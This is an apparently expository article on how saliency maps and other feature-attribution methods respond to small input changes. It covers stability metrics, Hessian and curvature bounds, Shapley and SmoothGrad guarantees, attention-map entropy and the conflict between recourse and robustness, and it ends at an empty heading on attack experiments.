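# The sensitivity of saliency maps and other attribution methods to small input changes, and whether combining methods makes explanations more robust

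## What attribution maps compute and how their stability is measured

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each feature of the input (such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a review or an entry on a loan form) a score for its part in the prediction. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a picture the same size as the photograph, bright where the scores are high, called a saliency map or attribution map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests that a map could show doctors which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

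The scores can be unstable, however. Two photographs that look identical to a person may get the same label from a model but very different maps, and an attacker can create such pairs. Different methods also give different maps for the same photograph. Researchers have therefore studied how stable the maps are, and whether combining the outputs of several methods into one explanation, called an aggregate, gives a more stable result than the individual maps. The answers depend on the method and the measure of stability, so both need exact definitions.

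### Methods built on the gradient

A classifier $f$, typically a neural network, takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and computes a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". It predicts the class with the highest score. The score is usually the raw number computed before the network's last step turns all the scores into probabilities. A probability, unlike a raw score, can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

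The gradient of the score is the list of its slopes,

$$\nabla f_c(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

Entry $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and every other feature stays put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into a map for deep image networks. Their reasoning started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The gradient map is therefore

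$$\phi_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

with the largest of the three colour values standing for each pixel. It shows which pixels need the smallest change to move the score the most.

The gradient measures how the score would respond to a small change in the input, so it may not show why the score is high. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the function's only feature gets no credit for the output.

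Gradient times input, $\phi_i(x) = x_i \, \partial f_c / \partial x_i$, estimates how much each feature contributed to the score. In a linear model the estimate is exact, because feature $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score. In a deep network it is only a local approximation, and it gives zero again in the example above. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel whose value is 0 always receives zero attribution. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

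Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with the levelling-off. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, often an all-black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness, and in the one-variable example the feature gets the full credit of 1. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores now divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the features, so a different baseline can change them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point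 $(1, 1)$. The two features get $1/2$ each with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 with a baseline of $(1, 0)$. The choice of path and the number of points on it also matter, and researchers are still designing variants that depend less on such choices, including Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) in *FRInGe*.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

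Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, with little visible gain beyond 50 copies. Like the gradient map, the averaged map measures the model's sensitivity to small input changes, but over a neighbourhood of $x$ instead of at the single point. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

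### Methods that change the backward pass or remove parts of the input

Software computes a gradient by sending a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the signal through only if the unit was active for this input. Guided Backpropagation adds a condition, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) sets beside the ordinary rule: the signal must be positive as well. If $a$ is the unit's activation and $s$ the signal arriving from above, the signal sent on is

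$$s' = s \cdot \mathbf{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[s > 0].$$

Guided backpropagation does not produce the true gradient of the class score. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it to visualize what the higher layers of a network have learned, by showing which parts of an image excite a given unit. Its use for explaining classifications came later.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and divides it among the units below, keeping the total the same at every layer. In the basic rule, unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ and connection weight $w_{ij}$ receives

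$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

so the relevance $R_j$ of each unit splits in proportion to what the units below fed into it. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by nearly zero. The question is how the score itself, rather than a change in it, distributes over the pixels. For ReLU networks without constant (bias) terms the answer turns out to equal gradient times input.

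Grad-CAM works with regions. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights every grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

$$\phi_p = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_p},$$

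where $p$ runs over the $Z$ positions of the grid. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map shows roughly where the network detected patterns that count in favour of the class.

Two further methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the model. LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, records the model's score for each copy and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

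$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\big(f_c(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts are present in the copy $x_z$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated fits. With a linear $g$, the coefficients are the attribution scores. They show which parts matter in the best simple imitation of the model near this input.

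Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the class score when only those features are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. This is the average amount that feature $i$ adds to the score as the features arrive one by one, taken over every possible order of arrival. Since there are $2^n$ sets, exact computation is out of reach for images, and the family of methods called SHAP mostly estimates the values. One such estimate is LIME with a particular choice of weights. The user must also decide what an absent feature is. Filling in reference values gives one result, and averaging over the values that the other features make likely gives another whenever the features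 are correlated.

So the methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number and so determines the output along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other.

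### Comparing two maps

To measure stability, researchers compare the attribution maps $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x + \delta)$ that the same method produces for an input $x$ and an almost identical input $x + \delta$. They also check that the prediction has not changed. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) keeps the perturbation small by limiting the change in each pixel to a fixed amount $\epsilon$. The perturbation can be random or adversarial, meaning that someone searched for it. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives an example of an adversarial perturbation that changed a network's probability for "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look remarkably different.

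Ghorbani and colleagues count a prediction as unchanged if the label stays the same. But the label can stay the same while its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.51. The model's behaviour has then changed, so a different map is less surprising than in the case of the mastiff.

The most widely used comparisons look at rankings. Let $T_k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scored features. Top-k overlap is

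$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x + \delta)|}{k}.$$

Ghorbani and colleagues use the top 1,000 pixels, and *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the top half of the words in a sentence. Two unrelated rankings of $n$ features share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, which is about 2% for 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image but 50% for half the words of a sentence. An overlap of 50% would therefore be fairly good for the image but no better than chance for the sentence.

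Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ before and $r'_i$ after, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for reversed ones. In a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Ties can distort the measure. For example, *A Note about* (2018) reports a correlation above 0.8 between random vectors when half of their entries are zero in both. This is one of several reasons researchers dispute what such comparisons show.

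Sensitivity measures the distance between the maps and ignores the ranking. It comes as an average or as a maximum over small perturbations:

$$\text{Sens}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|, \qquad \text{Sens}_{\text{max}} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r}\|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|.$$

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines the maximum in this form. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses both versions and counts only neighbours for which the model's output is the same. The average measures how much an explanation typically changes, while the maximum measures how much an attacker could change it. Researchers usually estimate the maximum by sampling random perturbations and taking the largest change, which can underestimate the true maximum but not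 overestimate it. Multiplying a method's scores by ten also multiplies both measures by ten, so a fair comparison between methods has to normalize the scores first.

The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides by the size of the perturbation:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

They search for the worst case with an optimizer limited to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. For categorical data, where a tiny change has no meaning, they take the maximum over pairs of real examples that lie close together. They set no threshold for a good value and use the estimate only to compare methods. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump at a single point. The ratio has no upper limit there, while the distance between two maps stays finite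 as long as the scores are bounded.

### Four pixels

For example, suppose a row of four pixels has the scores $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, and after an invisible perturbation the scores are $(0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2)$. The top two pixels are the first and second before the change and the second and third after it, so top-2 overlap is 50%, which is also the chance level for two out of four. The ranks go from $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ to $(4, 1, 2, 3)$, so the squared differences add up to 12 and the rank correlation is $1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* sets negative correlations to zero, and would record 0. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores is $\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 0.35. If the perturbation had length 0.1, the ratio in the Lipschitz estimate would be about 3.5.

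The two maps are unrelated by the ranking measures, although most of the second map is the first shifted by one pixel, which few viewers would notice on a real photograph. All these measures compare the maps position by position, so a score that moves to the neighbouring pixel counts as just as wrong as one that moves to the opposite corner. The centre of mass of the scores, which Ghorbani and colleagues use to approximate where a viewer looks, moves by 0.6 of a pixel.

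If the scores instead change to $(0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02)$, the Euclidean distance is again 0.35, but the ranking is unchanged, so the top-2 overlap is 100% and the rank correlation is 1. A method can therefore look stable by one measure and unstable by another on the same pair of maps.

### Robustness and faithfulness

None of these measures checks whether a map is right about the model. That is the job of faithfulness measures, which alter or remove features and compare the change in the model's output with the change that the scores imply. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, is the average squared error of that comparison:

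$$\text{Infid} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi(x) - (f_c(x) - f_c(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a perturbation large enough to matter, such as the removal of a square patch. Lower is better. Bhatt and colleagues use a correlation in place of the squared error, between the summed scores of randomly chosen features and the drop in output when those features go to a baseline value.

Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on the perturbations included in the average. Take $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ again, where integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Setting one feature to zero lowers the output by 1, which the gradient predicts exactly, while integrated gradients predicts a drop of $1/2$. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, but here integrated gradients is exact and the gradient predicts a drop of 2. Yeh and colleagues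 prove more generally that many existing methods have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of perturbation. For vanishingly small changes to single pixels, the best explanation is the gradient. For one particular distribution over sets of removed features, multiplying the best explanation by the input gives the Shapley value.

Three properties are easy to confuse. A prediction is robust if small changes to the input don't change it. An explanation is robust if small input changes that don't change the prediction also barely change the explanation's scores. An explanation is faithful if its scores match how the model's output changes when the scored features change. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a pathology program that correctly classifies two indistinguishable images as malignant but marks a different area as decisive in each. Its prediction is robust but its explanation is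 not, so a doctor who used the map to choose a biopsy site would have reason to worry.

A method can easily be robust without being faithful. Yeh and colleagues observe that a method that returned the same map for every input would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible, but would explain nothing. Guided Backpropagation has a similar problem in practice. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) measured its average sensitivity on the image network VGG16 at 0.52, against 0.99 for the gradient map. But Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that its maps look much the same when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so its stability owes little to what the network learned. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) also found that the overlap between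 the maps of clean and adversarially perturbed images was unrelated to how faithful the maps were.

A faithful map can also be unstable. The gradient exactly measures the model's local sensitivity to each pixel, even when it changes sharply between neighbouring images. If the model responds differently to $x$ and $x + \delta$, a map that stayed the same would fail to show that difference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, using different parts of it in different images. They argue that whether the map should show the noisy pixels depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see them, but someone who wants to learn about the photographed object needs a map that leaves them out, which may require the explanation to be more stable than the model.

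## Why a map can change when the prediction does not

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is enough to produce the effect. Image networks contain many units of this kind, because pooling layers pass on the largest of several neighbouring values. Suppose the input moves from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$. Each feature changes by only 0.01, and the output is 1.00 both times. Before the move, however, the output equals $x_1$, so a small change in $x_1$ affects it and a small change in $x_2$ does nothing. After the move it is the other way round, so the gradient map flips from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Other methods respond to the same move very differently:

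| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | (0.50, 0) | (0.48, 0.02) | 0.03 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 |

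Integrated gradients scores flip with a zero baseline because the feature that is larger at the input is also larger along the whole line from the baseline. With the baseline $(0.5, 0)$, $x_2$ becomes the larger feature only at the very end of the line to the second input, so the scores barely change.

Before the move, $x_1$ alone gives an output of 1.00, $x_2$ alone gives 0.99, and both together give 1.00. Adding $x_1$ first therefore raises the output by 1.00, and adding it second raises it by 0.01, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.505. The SmoothGrad score of $x_1$ is the share of noisy copies in which $x_1$ is the larger feature.

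Four of the five methods do equally badly on a ranking measure. The function treats its two features alike and the move swaps their values, so any method that also treats the features alike must swap their scores. The top feature therefore changes for both the Shapley values and the gradient. The methods differ in how far the scores move, which depends on the corner in the function where $x_1 = x_2$.

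Since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, the corner comes from a ReLU. The softplus function rounds it off:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Softplus gets closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ increases. With softplus in place of the ReLU, the gradient for $x_1$ is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$. At the first input this is 0.99995 for $\beta = 1000$, so the map still flips almost completely. For $\beta = 1$ it is 0.5025, and the map hardly changes. But the softplus version with $\beta = 1$ outputs 1.69 at both inputs instead of 1.00, so the stable map describes a noticeably different function.

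### The Hessian and the number of pixels

For smooth functions, second derivatives measure how fast the gradient changes. Ghorbani and colleagues start from the approximation

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes with feature $j$. The gradient map can change only if the model is non-linear, because a linear model has a Hessian of zero and therefore the same gradient map for every input.

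The simplest non-linear case is a single unit, $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$, with weights $w$ and a curved function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and a perturbation changes every entry of the gradient by the same proportion,

$$\frac{(w^\top \delta)\, g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $w^\top\delta = \epsilon\|w\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training and preprocessing usually keep the Euclidean length of $w$ roughly fixed, but the L1 norm can still grow with the number of inputs. If $w$ has $n$ equal weights and Euclidean length 1, its L1 norm is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour image from CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

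So many changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, $w^\top\delta$ is typically only about $\epsilon$, however many pixels there are. In this model, the square root of the dimension is therefore also the factor by which the effect of a searched perturbation exceeds that of a random one. Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps of CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than maps of the larger ImageNet images, as the analysis would suggest, although they also used a different network for each dataset.

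The one-unit model only partly explains why maps change. All its scores change by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same and a map normalized to add up to 1 does not change. In this model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most.

A network with a layer of several units has neither limitation. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$ for weight vectors $w_j$ at right angles to each other. The gradient is now a mixture of all the $w_j$, and a perturbation changes it by

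$$\sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)\,(w_j^\top\delta)\, w_j.$$

A perturbation along one vector $w_k$ changes only that vector's share of the mixture, so some pixels gain importance relative to others. The map changes most along the single $w_k$ with the largest value of $|v_k\, g''(w_k^\top x)|\,\|w_k\|^2$. The output changes fastest along the gradient, which generally points in a different direction. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions in a trained network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be perpendicular. When they are, a perturbation can change the map a lot while hardly changing the prediction.

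None of this applies directly to a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. Within each piece the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero, but at the border between two pieces the gradient jumps, as it does at $x_1 = x_2$ in the example. Researchers usually replace ReLU with softplus and analyse that network instead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) avoids the replacement by explaining the logarithm of the class probability, which is curved even when the raw score is not.

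### Moving along a surface of equal output

The Hessian covers perturbations in every direction, including those that change the prediction. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, consider only perturbations that leave the output unchanged. The inputs with the same output $c$ form a surface, $S = \{x : f(x) = c\}$, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. When a hiker follows a contour line around a hill, the height stays the same but the uphill direction turns. The gradient turns in the same way along $S$, and it turns more where the surface bends more sharply.

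In the example, the inputs with $\max(x_1, x_2) = 1$ form a right angle with its corner at $(1, 1)$. The two inputs lie on different sides of the corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

Let $h(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the gradient map with its signs kept and its length set to 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For a network with softplus units and two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on $S$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

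$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ within the surface. The curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ is the maximum rate at which the perpendicular direction turns with distance along the surface near $p$. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The theorem requires the nearby part of the surface to be connected and the gradient there to be longer than a fixed positive number. Without the second condition, the gradient's direction could change sharply where the gradient is almost zero. The second derivative of softplus is never more than $\beta/4$, so the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the layers' weights. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so it is bounded too. Adding up the change in direction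 along the path from $p_0$ to $p$ then bounds the total change.

The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharp the bends can be. In the rounded version of the maximum, the curvature in the middle of the bend is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a path of length 0.014, the normalized map can change by at most 0.010, and it does change by that amount. With $\beta = 1000$, the path is about 0.019 long and the limit is about 13, which excludes nothing because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. For a ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, the theorem provides no guarantee.

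The other factor is the distance between the two inputs along the surface, which can be much greater than the straight-line distance. If the surface is folded, two images that look identical may be far apart on it, so their maps may differ greatly even where the curvature is moderate.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove the bound only for the gradient map. They expect similar results for layer-wise relevance propagation and other methods that change the backward pass, because their attacks also worked on those methods. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the two analyses measure nearly the same thing, because the curvature is the Hessian rescaled by a factor that depends on the gradient's length.

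### Bounds for methods that average or remove

A function $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. The maximum is Lipschitz with constant 1, since its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Its gradient jumps at the corner, so the gradient is not Lipschitz with any constant.

This is why the Shapley values in the table are much more stable than the gradient. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) makes the general point that guarantees for methods that remove features rely on the Lipschitz constant of the model itself, while those for gradient-based methods rely on the Lipschitz constant of the model's gradient. A model with sharp corners can easily be Lipschitz continuous even though its gradient is not.

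Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derive a bound for Shapley values in which absent features are set to zero. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, each of these two outputs changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, because setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot push them further apart. The weights add up to 1, so the score of one feature changes by at most $2L\|x - x'\|$. Over all $n$ features together, in ordinary Euclidean distance,

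$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{n}\, L\, \|x - x'\|.$$

For the maximum, this guarantee allows a change of 0.04, and the actual change is 0.014. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor $2\sqrt{n}$ is 776, so the guarantee is weak unless the model's own constant is tiny. It also covers only exact Shapley values, and estimating them adds further error.

Few real networks have a small Lipschitz constant everywhere, so Khan and colleagues also prove a version of the result for models that satisfy the condition only for most pairs of nearby inputs. If the condition fails for a share $\alpha$ of these pairs, the bound on the Shapley values fails for at most a share $\beta$ (unrelated to the softplus parameter). This $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$, and is close to $\alpha$ if inputs that already contain zeros are rare in the data.

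SmoothGrad uses gradients but still has a guarantee without any limit on curvature. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study it together with a variant of LIME for continuous features, called C-LIME. C-LIME draws random inputs from a normal distribution around $x$ and fits a linear function to the model's outputs, with no weighting and no penalty for complicated fits. Although one method averages slopes and the other fits a line to outputs, Agarwal and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples both give the same scores:

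$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\text{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I).$$

The formula uses only the model's outputs, averaged over a region of width $\sigma$. When $x$ moves by much less than $\sigma$, the old and new regions overlap almost completely, so the average cannot change much even if the gradient jumps somewhere inside the region.

Agarwal and colleagues state the resulting Lipschitz constant as $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the greatest length of the model's gradient. This is slightly too small. In the example, $G = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, so their constant would allow the two maps to differ by at most 0.071, but they differ by 0.080. The constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; G/\sigma$, or about $0.8\,G/\sigma$, is large enough for every function. The main conclusions, that more noise gives a stronger guarantee and that the number of features does not matter, still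 hold.

The number of samples the methods need depends on the number of features. According to Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number sufficient for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but for C-LIME it grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments on datasets with 2 to 15 features, one or two hundred samples were enough for both methods, far fewer than the bounds require. But even in the two-feature example, with 50 noisy copies, each SmoothGrad score has a random error of about 0.07, which is larger than the true change of 0.056 in the score.

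### Attention maps

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many recent image models, provide another kind of map. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches. In each attention layer, every patch receives information from the others in proportion to a set of weights. An operation called softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. Many people display the weights as an image to show which patches the layer drew on, and use this map as an explanation.

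Attention weights are intermediate results of the computation and not slopes of its output, so the curvature of the output does not govern how much they change. Mehrpanah and colleagues relate their stability to entropy,

$$\text{Ent}(A) = -\sum_i A_i \log A_i,$$

which is zero when all the weight lies on one patch and highest when the weight is spread evenly. Their proposition concerns the lowest entropy that a layer can reach. The higher this minimum, the smaller the largest possible change in the map.

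With two patches, for instance, a layer that can put all its weight on either one can go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. If its entropy can never fall below that of $(0.6, 0.4)$, the greatest possible distance is 0.28. The proof generalizes this example. Raising the minimum entropy removes the most concentrated maps from the set of possible maps, and removing maps cannot increase the greatest distance between any two that remain.

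The proof limits the possible change but does not establish that a small perturbation of an image can cause it. It also assumes a fixed number of patches. A high minimum entropy is a poor way to make a layer robust, because the layer then gives nearly the same uniform map for every input.

A change in training can therefore help one kind of map and harm the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that training with a high learning rate, which adjusts the weights in larger steps, tends to lower the curvature of the output and so makes gradient maps more stable. But it also lets attention become more concentrated. In an image transformer with a maximum attention entropy of about 5.3, the average entropy of every layer was 5.3 at the lowest learning rate and between 4.0 and 4.9 at the highest. When they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, the high learning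 rate could make attention maps more stable too, though this depended heavily on the replacement function.

### Explanations that offer recourse

Someone whose loan application fails may want to know what to change to succeed. Researchers call such a change recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that providing recourse can conflict with robustness for every possible attribution method.

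Their definition has three ingredients. The person can change their features from $x$ to $y$ only within some distance $r$ (an income cannot double in a month), and there may be further restrictions, such as a limit on how many features can change. A utility $u(x, y)$ measures how much the person gains from the change. They are satisfied if the utility reaches a threshold $\tau$. Let $T(x)$ be the set of all $y$ within the person's reach that satisfy them. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

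$$\phi(x) = a\,(y - x) \quad\text{for some } a > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

The scores must point towards some change that would work. Any such direction will do, the scores can have any length, and where no change would work they can be anything. Robustness is an equally mild requirement here, since the scores only have to be a continuous function of the input, with no sudden jumps.

An attribution method cannot always both change continuously with the input and show everyone who can reach a goal which way to move. Take $f(x) = x^2$ with a single feature, and a person who wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can move by at most 1. Moving left works if $x \le 0.25$, and moving right works if $x \ge -0.25$. The score must therefore be negative below $-0.25$, where only moving left works, and positive above $0.25$, where only moving right works. A continuous score has to pass through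 zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

The general theorem assumes that the utility depends on $x$ and $y$ only through the model's outputs, that some change in output would satisfy a person whom the current output does not, and that the possible inputs include a line longer than $r$ along which people can move. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

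Existing methods either fail to provide recourse or can change abruptly. For $x^2$, SmoothGrad gives the score $2x$, which is continuous but zero at $x = 0$, so it gives no direction there. For $e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives a negative score everywhere except at 0. Someone at $x = 2$ who wants a lower output and can move by 1 should go right, but the negative score points left. Counterfactual explanations, which report the nearest input with the desired outcome, always give recourse where it exists, but they can change abruptly. If the desired outcomes lie outside a circle, the nearest one switches to the opposite side as a person crosses the centre.

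Fokkema and colleagues also give the example of a website that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model's score is the squared difference between their average brightnesses. In one rejected picture, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were zero at every pixel, although a darker background would have got it accepted. LIME and SHAP did not provide a useful direction either.

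The theorem guarantees only that some problematic models exist, but Fokkema and colleagues expect many more. The same argument applies whenever some people have to move one way, others have to move the opposite way and a group in between can do either. This is hard to avoid in a neural network, or even in a linear model with one squared feature. There is no conflict if the desired outcomes form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), as they do for linear classifiers. Each person then has a single nearest good outcome, which shifts smoothly as their features change.

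One way to avoid the conflict between recourse and robustness is to report all the directions that work instead of choosing one. If only one can be reported, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since an explanation meant to offer recourse is of little use if it doesn't provide it. The theorem matters less for other purposes. A map of absolute values contains no directions, and a developer who wants to know whether a classifier uses the background doesn't need any.

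### How often maps change

We cannot tell from these results how often the maps of ordinary images change a lot. The changes can be small everywhere even when their upper bound is large, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that Lipschitz bounds for networks are rarely tight. The frequency depends on where the inputs lie. If the two features in the first example are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 4% of inputs are close enough to the corner for a change of 0.01 per feature to flip the gradient map. If the direction of each change is random, the map flips for about 1% of inputs.

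A trained network has many such corners. An image is probably close to some of them, but each one usually accounts for only a small part of the gradient. Whether the jumps add up or cancel out depends on the trained weights and the images, so only experiments on real networks can settle it.

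## Attack experiments: perturbations designed to change the map

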